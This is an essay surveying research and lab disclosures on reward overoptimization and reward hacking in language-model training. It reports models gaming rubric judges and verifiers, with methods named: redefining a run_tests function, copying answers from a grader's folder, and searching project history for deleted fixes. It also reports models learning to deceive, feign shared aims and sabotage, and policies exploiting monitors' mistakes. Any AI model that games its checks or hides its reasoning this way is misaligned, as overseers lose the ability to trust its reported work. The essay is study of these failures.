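The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails and is 100 for a perfect match. The panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge both scored about 80, while the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two training judges differ by only four to six points on this measure, yet by the panel's count the weak judge gave about seven times as many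 wrong credits during training as the strong judge. A small difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can become a large one once a policy is trained to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The researchers sorted about 53,000 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as listing two symptoms where the rubric required three. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related claim or a mere mention of the topic instead of what the criterion required. The strong judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with either judge.

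Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint takes a lot of money, so the researchers also propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. Then they compute how probable the policy finds each answer without the rubric and with it:

gap = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)], per token

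The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked.

This works because the policy can follow the rubric once it sees it. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training. But the gap measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric overlooks.

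### What a better judge can't fix

By the end of that strong-judge medical run, the panel preferred the original model's answers on most prompts when it judged without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's scores rose for completeness (4.6 to 5.6) but fell for factual correctness (4.9 to 4.0), relevance (5.9 to 4.8) and especially conciseness (5.7 to 2.8). The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

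The Scale AI researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 28% to 43%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Disclaimers rose most, from 26% to 60%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer contains, but not every way an answer might be misleading or bloated.

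How much worse the trained model became depends on what people want from an answer. The "rubric-free" judges were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, which counts heavily against long answers. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's answers lengthened less, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own test prompts. Length also explains part of the loss of accuracy. Answers that met more "presence" criteria contained more false claims, but they contained more claims overall, and the proportion of false ones was unrelated to the rubric score. A patient who reads a longer answer in full would still encounter more errors.

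Overall quality fell less when the model was trained under the strong judge instead of the weak one. By one panel member's ratings, the drop shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The trained model came closest to matching its starting point in the science run, but even there it won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons. Better judges of this kind may also bring little further improvement, since GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

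Some criteria would do harm even under a perfect judge. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One of its 16 criteria requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, while another requires two synonymous medical terms to appear at least twice each. A judge that enforced the second criterion faithfully would teach the policy to repeat itself.

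A broad criterion, such as one that forbids any medically incorrect statement, would catch the aspirin advice in the warfarin example. But it is much harder to judge, because checking every claim takes more knowledge than looking for one warning. In the Scale AI sample, criteria that required such checks carried only 3.6% of the weight. Better judges could therefore reduce the damage from omissions, but only if rubric writers also include broader criteria.

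### How quickly a policy finds a planted bias

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has started to exploit, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two copies of the same 27-billion-parameter model as judges. One scores the answer against the rubric. The other checks only for the planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains it. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. The eight runs trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias, once on instruction-following prompts and once on HealthBench prompts.

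Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measurements pass a threshold. These are the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It never appeared in the other two runs, one of which rewarded blessings on instruction-following prompts and the other the format on HealthBench prompts. They suspect that the policy produced these features by chance so rarely that it would have needed more steps to discover the bonus.

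Policies found a feature sooner when it already tended to accompany good answers. An odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, measures this tendency. A value of 1 means that the feature is as common in successful answers as in failed ones. On instruction-following prompts, hacking began at step 116 for the certain words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). HealthBench followed broadly the same pattern. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, policies will find the least suspicious biases first, such as a preference for extra detail, because good answers share those features.

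The HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but was between 36.1 and 44.4 after hacking. This damage did not always show up in scores on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark graded by a language model. The policy that learned to praise itself on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias.

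Because the researchers planted the biases, the results show how fast a small policy finds a bonus, but not how often real judges have such biases. The bonus was also large, given that the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as success. Even so, no run showed reward hacking within the 10 or 20 steps that Karpathy mentioned, though step counts are hard to compare. The "clean" score also came from a language model, so it may not reveal natural biases that the policy was exploiting at the same time.

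### Repairing the rubric

The simplest repair keeps the criteria unchanged but counts only some of them at a time. At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* omits a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, usually 30% or 50%, and applies the usual formula to the rest. It uses the same subset for all answers to a prompt, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns a reward only some of the time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, which still grades every criterion.

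The researchers trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on new prompts with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and ResearchQA contains questions about research topics. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | No dropout | 50% dropout |
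|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, best checkpoint | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, best checkpoint | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| ResearchQA, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. On ResearchQA, the policy trained without it had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the policy with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would have gained only 0.3 points from dropout on HealthBench-Hard and 2.3 on ResearchQA. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties clearly raised the peak too.

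Some of the smaller gains may be noise. The largest gain on HealthBench-Hard, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that averaged 26.2 late in training. A repeat of that run averaged 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The researchers ran almost every other setting only once. The ResearchQA gains are less likely to be noise, since dropout helped there at all three policy sizes and at both rates.

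Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words, so dropping one copy leaves the others to reward the same trick. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping or keeping each group as a unit raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8 comes from a comparison with that weak repeat run.

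CARE rewrites the rubric during training, the rubric equivalent of refreshing a reward model. Li and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 write a reference answer to each of about 10,000 prompts, giving it the rubric. They then chose about 9,000 training prompts from those where two other frontier models both accepted the reference answer. At every training step, a 72-billion-parameter judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the reference. If the policy has exploited a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero. If not, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

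One user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote a Python program. The judge had a reference answer containing the broadcast, and it added a rule against programming scripts.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the policy's answers with reference answers. With a fixed rubric, a 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With CARE, it was still rising when training ended at step 300, and the final policy won 47% of comparisons. Prohibitions alone kept the win rate stable but lower, while sharper criteria alone raised it quickly until about step 200, and then it fell. Each prompt came up only about three times, so a revised rubric could influence the policy at most twice more. Three hundred steps may be too few to show whether the improvement lasts.

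The reference answers were essential. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when it had a reference answer and with 67.1% when it didn't. The policy trained without references scored 77.4 on InfoBench, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 81.2 for a policy trained on the original fixed rubrics. A judge that can't reliably recognize loopholes will forbid good answers, and this does more harm when those answers get zero reward. This could be a problem for a leading laboratory, which may have no stronger model to write the references. It could pay experts to write them, or have its own model write them with the rubric in its prompt, since the Scale AI policy scored three times as high when it was shown the rubric.

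*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding loopholes in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric, a separate model confirms that the answer is bad, and another revises the rubric until the answer loses points. The cycle repeats up to seven times. The paper distinguishes criteria that a rubric omits from criteria that it leaves too vague. In its example of an omission, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia.

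The repaired rubrics ranked pairs of answers correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The gain did not come from longer rubrics, because the average number of criteria on one benchmark suite rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

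The evidence from training is more limited. Yang and colleagues trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, and their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the margins over the best rival were often small, such as 42.4 against 42.2 on one chat benchmark. They describe their evidence of less reward hacking as indirect, because it consists of gains that remain after correcting for answer length and style. Baldo and colleagues also found that accuracy on fixed pairs of answers poorly predicts how a reward behaves in training. The attacking model gets only a few attempts per prompt, whereas a policy in training makes thousands across many prompts.

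### Larger policies

Nearly all the policies in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The Scale AI researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 of 475 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 of 450 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, it was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint. That run therefore shows growing exploitation but no decline in quality, and it ended too early to show whether a decline would have followed.

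The *Rubric Dropout* runs also suggest that larger policies are somewhat less prone to overoptimization. Without dropout, the share of HealthBench-Hard criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected was 58% for a policy of 1.7 billion parameters, 47% for 4 billion and 40% for 8 billion. A more capable policy actually meets more of the criteria, so the judge has fewer chances to give undeserved credit. But quality fell after its peak at every size, by 16 to 22 points on ResearchQA, with no clear trend across sizes.

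The Rufus-Air team saw no serious hacking by a much larger policy in its instruction-following stage, but programs did much of the checking there.

The Scale AI researchers tested the larger policies only under the weak judge, so their results don't show whether a strong judge would be as hard for a 32-billion-parameter policy to exploit as it was for one with 7 billion. GPT-OSS-120B was far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter policy whose answers it graded. A leading laboratory may not have that advantage, because the policy it is training can be as capable as the best judge available.

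## Replacing learned rewards with programmatic checks

A test suite doesn't have to be as capable as the policy it checks, because it only runs the code and records whether the code passes. A laboratory with no judge stronger than its own policy can therefore still train against tests. Programmatic checks also looked harder to game. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rule-based rewards instead of a neural reward model, partly because a policy may learn to hack a neural reward model in large-scale reinforcement learning.

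If most laboratories have replaced learned rewards with programmatic checks, overoptimization may no longer matter, even though no one has solved it. This would require that most reinforcement learning uses programmatic checks, that policies don't game these checks as they game learned rewards, and that whatever still depends on learned rewards is unimportant. Published pipelines partly support the first condition. But policies do game programmatic checks, and much of what people ask a chatbot for can't be checked by a program.

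### What open-weight developers report

Several recent technical reports describe the mix of rewards. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token. NVIDIA described three of its models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), and DeepSeek described its V4 models. The percentages for Mellum 2 are shares of the roughly 260,000 prompts used to train the version that answers without reasoning at length first.

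| Model | Rewards from programs | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | A stage that mixes many kinds of task | A separate RLHF stage |
| Mellum 2 | Mathematics 23%, code 22%, instruction following 19%, tool use 14%, reasoning puzzles 13%, multiple-choice knowledge 9% | A judge for free-form outputs |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that rules or tests can check | A generative reward model, guided by rubrics, for harder-to-check tasks |
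| Nemotron 3 Ultra | A "verifiable reward" stage with more than a dozen kinds of task, including chat and safety | A reward model that picks chat examples for supervised fine-tuning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Tests for code, and answer checks for images and video | A reward model for part of the general stage, a judge for mathematics and science answers, and RLHF for one specialist model |

Mellum 2 best fits the argument that programmatic checks sidestep reward model overoptimization. JetBrains says that every training prompt has an unambiguous programmatic check, so it never had to train a reward model whose noise could dominate the learning signal, though the judge in its grading service seems to conflict with that claim. The run behind these percentages lasted 500 steps of 4,096 answers, or about 2 million answers, with no KL penalty. JetBrains notes that other large open projects have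 dropped the penalty too. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage used only about one-eighteenth as many answers. Developers are evidently willing to optimize much harder against programs than against a reward model.

Reports use the word "verifiable" broadly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments (sets of tasks, each with its own scoring method) in its verifiable-reward stage, including some for chat and safety. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, also extends this kind of training to general chat. No program can rate the quality of a chat answer, so a stage like this must either use a learned judge for some prompts or check something narrower than quality, and readers can't tell which from the stage's name.

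Learned rewards can also shape a policy before reinforcement learning begins. NVIDIA used best-of-n sampling to build chat examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra's supervised fine-tuning. It sampled several answers to each prompt from GLM-5, another developer's model, and kept the one that NVIDIA's own reward model scored highest.

Nemotron 3.5 Super comes closest to giving the split between verifiers and reward models. After a general stage of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained specialist models from the same checkpoint and distilled them into one, in two rounds. The "alignment teacher", a chat specialist trained mainly by RLHF, handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. That is about 27% of all distillation prompts, more than any other specialist handled. NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish the split for the general stage, which was far larger.

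Whether the reasoning specialist was trained with programmatic checks depends on the definition. Its training prompts were 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. Tests scored the programs, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the science and mathematics answers. Checking a final answer is easier than rating an essay, and such a judge is probably harder to fool. But it is still a learned component, and only the 5% of prompts in competitive programming had rewards that came entirely from running a program.

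Verifiers and answer-checking judges together seem to account for most of the reinforcement learning in these pipelines. But three of the five models in the table come from one company, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish a comparable breakdown for their flagship models.

### How a verifier fails

A reward model that overrates length gives slightly more reward for each extra sentence, so the policy drifts toward longer responses, whereas a flaw in a verifier usually earns the policy nothing until the policy finds it and receives full reward for exploiting it.

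In *Steering RL Training*, researchers from the MATS mentoring programme deliberately built a flaw of this sort. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The environment scored each answer by calling a function named run_tests, and the prompt mentioned that name. If the model's code defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real tests. Before this training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. In every run it learned to do so by step 80 to 100, and after 200 steps it passed by cheating in about 79% of test answers. In another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. A model trained without the loophole almost never did either.

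The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why the trick became dominant. If all the honest answers to a problem fail, a single answer that overwrites the tests scores far above its group's average, so the update makes the trick more common in the next batch, where it is rewarded again. With 256 answers per step, a rate of 0.09% would produce an attempt every four or five steps, so training had attempts to reinforce almost from the start.

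This flaw is in one place, so a developer can remove it completely by preventing the policy's code from redefining the tests. Running the real tests then confirms the fix. Retraining a reward model offers no such assurance, as Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment showed.

Until the flaw is fixed, however, the damage is close to total. The reward on an affected task doesn't show whether the policy can do it, and in some of the MATS runs the policy gave correct solutions less and less often. Gao and colleagues' smooth curve, with its gentle peak, describes this poorly. A developer watching the training reward would just see what looked like a sudden improvement in programming ability.

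Patching also requires somebody to notice the flaw, and a laboratory may train on thousands of environments. The MATS researchers therefore tried monitors that flag suspected cheating during training, and penalized the flagged answers. A perfect monitor kept cheating near zero, and the resulting models solved more problems than models trained without any loophole. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, the policy still learned to cheat in one run, and the average rate was 15%. But a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, held the rate at 0% despite classifying only 80% of answers correctly. As with reward models, accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work in training. In some cases the policy learned to exploit the monitor's mistakes. Guarding verifiers with learned monitors brings back the original problem of policies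 exploiting a learned model's errors, though a monitor has a much narrower task than a reward model.

A programmatic reward can be overoptimized even when the program works as written, if its designer specified the wrong thing to reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of simple grid games in which the score the agent sees can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. In a boat race, the agent should complete laps but earns points for stepping on arrow tiles, and GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one tile. When they trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on such games, the visible score rose while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The prompts did not state the goal, which explains part of the failure, since telling another model to complete laps raised its hidden score in the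 boat race from −9 to 22, out of about 45.

### Exploits in released models

Outsiders can test whether a leading laboratory's finished models look for shortcuts, though they can't watch models gaming its verifiers during training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in a workspace laid out like those of common public benchmarks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a folder of the grader's files, which the instructions never mentioned, and copied the answers from there.

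DeepSeek-V3 exploited the set-up in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero did so in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so the difference comes from post-training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's post-training centred on supervised fine-tuning. The gap could come from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning or from its lack of supervised fine-tuning, and Thaman calls the result an association.

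The paper's smaller figures also call for caution. Each model attempted about 60 separately scored steps in each of four task families, so a single exploit should put a family's rate above 1%. V3's reported rates run from 0.4% to 0.8%, so they can't simply be the number of exploits divided by the number of steps. The overall gap is probably wide enough to remain despite some error.

Two results from the same benchmark suggest that training on verifiers need not lead to cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks, and their exploit rates on harder versions, 1.8% and 1.2%, were too low to distinguish from zero with samples this small. Verifier flaws can also be widespread but easy to fix. Ordinary precautions, such as restricting which files the model could read and protecting the grader's files, cut the average exploit rate across all models from 6.5%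 to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

A policy may still look for leaked answers after the environment has been fixed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment with no answer left to find. The 20 tasks were real changes to Linux and two other large open-source projects, chosen because models solved them only some of the time. Gui blocked the network, made the files read-only, and deleted every trace of later versions from the project's history. Eight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, attempted each task three times, and nearly all searched for the answer on some tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, asked to fix a fault in Linux, reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an early point and that the real fix might still be in the copy. It searched the history for deleted versions, tried to reach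 the internet, and looked through the disk for another copy of the code, then gave up and worked out a plan itself.

Attempts to cheat were rare on the easiest tasks. Gui's definition of cheating is broad. It includes listing the software installed on the machine, which a programmer might do for honest reasons. Gui concedes this for one task, where every model listed the software. Claude Opus 4.8, included as a baseline, was flagged only on that task.

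Gui believes that the models acquired the habit during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked answers. This is plausible because developers commonly build training environments by copying a whole project and rewinding it to before a fix, and a careless rewind leaves that fix in the files. But Gui had no access to any developer's training and didn't test the explanation. Claude Opus 4.8's clean record shows that a capable coding model needn't behave this way, but not what Anthropic did differently.

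Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, reports a worse consequence. A model learned to hack coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses in its own training, and, according to Thaman's summary, its misbehaviour spread well beyond coding. In some evaluations it deceived people, pretended to share its developer's aims and took actions resembling sabotage. *Steering RL Training* describes two countermeasures that reduced the effect. One was a penalty for hacks that the developers could identify with certainty. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as a form of disobedience. When the MATS researchers tried inoculation against hacking itself, it gave only modest, inconsistent protection.

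The study shows that a flaw in a verifier can limit a model's safety, but it doesn't show how often hacks in ordinary training spread in this way. Nothing in it suggests that the damage would keep the model's coding scores from rising. A training run with a flawed verifier could therefore improve benchmark results and still produce a model that the laboratory shouldn't release.

### What no program checks

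Suppose someone asks for a letter of condolence under 200 words that names the person who died. A program can count the words and search for the name, but it can't determine whether the letter is kind or whether a particular memory belongs in it. Instruction-following verifiers mostly check simple properties like word count. The same limit applies to advice. A program can confirm that a lease summary has five sections without detecting that it misstates the break clause.

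JetBrains tested the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly, both before and after reinforcement learning. The results give some idea of how training mainly on verifiers affects behavior the verifiers don't check.

| What the test measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use over several turns | 43.1 | 66.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 41.7 |
| Programming problems | 30.9 | 37.2 |
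| Following checkable instructions | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| MixEval, which JetBrains groups with conversation | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| Wins against an older open model, by a judge's preference | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Noticing a false premise in a question | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests (lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 |

The skills that programs had scored improved a lot, and conversation hardly changed. The rate of harmful answers nearly tripled, from 8.4 to 23.1, although the policy had exploited nothing. None of the six kinds of training task concerned safety, so no reward discouraged the policy from losing its earlier caution. The policy also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous (81.2% against 78.3%), which suggests that it had grown more compliant in general. JetBrains reports one model per stage, and other language models graded the harm tests, but the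 increase in harmful answers is large enough that it is hard to attribute to noise.

Style can slip in the same way. In an early run, the version meant to answer briefly began thinking aloud, repeatedly writing "wait" and "let me check", and the verifier didn't penalize this because it checked only whether the final answer was right. JetBrains then counted such words and cut the reward when there were too many, which reduced the average in mathematics answers from 7.3 to 0.6. This programmatic check on tone is crude, since a policy could learn to ramble in words that aren't on the list.

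Chat quality rose more slowly than coding and reasoning in the first round of Nemotron 3.5 Super's distillation, so NVIDIA ran a second round that gave a larger share to the alignment teacher. Image and video skills also lagged even though they had verifiers, so slow progress isn't unique to learned rewards. To train the alignment teacher, NVIDIA used a generative reward model that compared each answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 and averaged its scores over a set of criteria. Using a fixed answer keeps the standard constant, but it also rewards any habit the reward model happens to prefer to Gemma's style. NVIDIA relied on this reward for the largest single share of its distillation prompts.

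For a programming assistant like Mellum 2, it may be sensible to leave conversational ability roughly where fine-tuning put it. A company selling a general assistant can't stop there, and as its models master more of the work that programs can check, its customers will pay more attention to the skills that can't be checked this way.

### Sidestepped, moved or solved

Programmatic checks have not solved reward overoptimization, because both the verifiers and the learned rewards in these studies have exploitable errors. But it is fair to say that they sidestep the problem in mathematics and competitive programming, where a policy can train on millions of answers with no KL penalty and the reward probably isn't what limits its improvement.

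Programmatic checks are better described as moving the difficulty than removing it. Part of it went into building environments, where engineers have to find leaks but can close them exactly. Another part stayed with chat, writing and advice, which now get a smaller share of the training but still use rewards that drift. For capability, this is a good trade for the laboratories, since a leak affects only one environment until someone repairs it. It's a worse trade for safety. An over-optimized reward model tends to produce answers that are too long or too flattering, while a leaky test suite rewards a policy for looking where it shouldn't, and if Gui is right about the cause, the policy keeps doing so after the leak is closed.

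## What laboratories publish about reward failures in training, and why so little

Gui could only guess why the models he tested searched for leaked answers, because outsiders can't see how a developer trained its model. They can read the system card that the developer publishes with the model, which describes its tests, risks and some of its training. The cards from OpenAI and Anthropic contain many measurements of how the finished model behaves, but very little about the rewards used to train it.

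### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in two short paragraphs. OpenAI says it filters its data, partly to reduce personal information, and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. It does not name any reward model, judge or verifier. The description opens with the same stock phrase as the one in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published six months earlier.

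Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better behaviour to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't explain there what it changed. It also says that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions.

The closest thing to a measurement of reward failures during training is of what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This became slightly more common during training, as it had with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the increase varied between datasets. But a model that thinks about its grader hasn't necessarily cheated, and one that exploits its grader may not write about it. The trend is a reason to examine the rewards more closely, but it doesn't show that any of them stopped tracking quality.

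OpenAI probably knows much more than this. It was already monitoring many of its large reinforcement learning runs for misbehaviour, and it now monitors all of Astra's tool use, including during training. It could presumably publish how often the policy tried to cheat and in which environments, as it does publish such counts for the finished model. When OpenAI simulated Astra doing coding work for its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

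OpenAI also notes that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the positive criteria in HealthBench, so a policy could game the rubric by writing more. The Scale AI researchers found the same fault in training. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, by 5.4 points and Astra's by only 3.5, since Astra wrote shorter answers. In this passage, OpenAI discusses only the evaluation and doesn't say whether it corrects its training rewards in the same way.

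Anthropic's cards contain similarly little about training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5, despite a long card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), one of his regular blog reviews of new cards, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 and earlier ones.

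Anthropic lists reward hacking among the subjects of the alignment assessment in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it compared the model's internal workings before and after post-training. According to *Reward Hacking*, Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on the Mythos Preview card, "task cheating" increased more than any other kind of misaligned behaviour. This suggests that post-training strengthened the tendency to cheat, but it doesn't show which rewards were responsible.

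Anthropic is more candid in its research. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, it deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on many production environments that were vulnerable to reward hacks, and the model learned to exploit them. Anthropic calls this a plausible picture of a real training run without its "significant effort" to prevent and detect hacking. It adds, "Our industry lacks a general solution to this problem". These statements don't show how many resources that effort takes, or whether a better reward would make Anthropic's models more capable. The experiment used exploitable environments, so it may be better evidence about verifiers than about learned rewards.

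Anthropic and OpenAI have also admitted to accidentally exposing models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour, to the reward function. If the reward depends on that reasoning, training can teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes monitoring less useful. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such incidents at Anthropic. In the latest, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI disclosed accidental grading of its own models' reasoning and investigated the consequences. Such errors in setting up the reward can occur whether or not it is over-optimized.

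Two companies are a small sample, and Google, Meta and xAI may disclose more or less.

### What open-weight developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models describe their rewards in technical reports, sometimes including the batch size or the share of prompts for each kind of task. The table compares two of these reports with what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

| Developer and model | Rewards in training | Trouble during training | Finished model |
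|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Penalties for cheating, with no reward model or judge named in the training passage | Slightly more reasoning about grading | Tests of cheating, deception, robustness and monitoring |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos models | Few details of training methods | Chains of thought exposed to the reward, and more task cheating after post-training | Tests of reward hacking, sabotage and honesty |
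| Amazon, Rufus-Air | Named reward model, prompts and settings | Two prompt sets that damaged other skills | Skill benchmarks and judged comparisons of chat |
| JetBrains, Mellum 2 | Kinds of check and their share of prompts | A version that thought aloud when it should have been brief | Skill benchmarks and harm tests |

Reports on open-weight models are more detailed, but they leave out most of what would reveal overoptimization. The Rufus-Air report, for example, omits independent scores for the iterations before and after the released one.

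When open-weight developers report a reward failure, they usually report a remedy too. JetBrains, for example, described its model's rambling along with the penalty that reduced it. Unexplained failures are less useful to other developers, so report writers have less reason to include them. Readers may therefore think reward failures are easier to fix than they are.

### Possible reasons for the silence

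Leading laboratories used to publish more. In 2022, OpenAI gave the number of labelers and prompts used for InstructGPT, and Anthropic described how its policies came to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. A convincing explanation of why they publish less now should involve something that has changed since then.

Commercial secrecy would explain this well, because these companies now compete for far more revenue. Anthropic also withholds details unrelated to rewards. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count and architecture of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Developers who release their weights have already given up much of their secrecy, and they describe their rewards more fully. Google DeepMind, for example, described the rewards it used to train its open Gemma 3 models.

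Secrecy is a better explanation for why laboratories withhold their training recipes than for why they withhold results about reward failures. A laboratory could plot its training reward against the scores of independent judges without revealing how it built the reward. OpenAI published such curves in 2022, although for small models.

Publishing a description of an exploit also carries the risk that it will end up in a later model's training data. In OpenAI's experiment with o3, training on invented documents about what graders reward was enough to change how the model wrote code. Public accounts of real graders could plausibly have a similar effect. A laboratory might also fear that a description would help others use the exploit, but this risk is less serious because outsiders can't submit answers to its private reward model.

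OpenAI doesn't apply this caution consistently. The Astra card describes a test in which the model could attack a planted package registry, a server that distributes software, and explains which weakness OpenAI built into it and what an attacker could steal. Since OpenAI published those details, fear of contaminating later training can't explain why it doesn't publish a simple count of exploits found during training.

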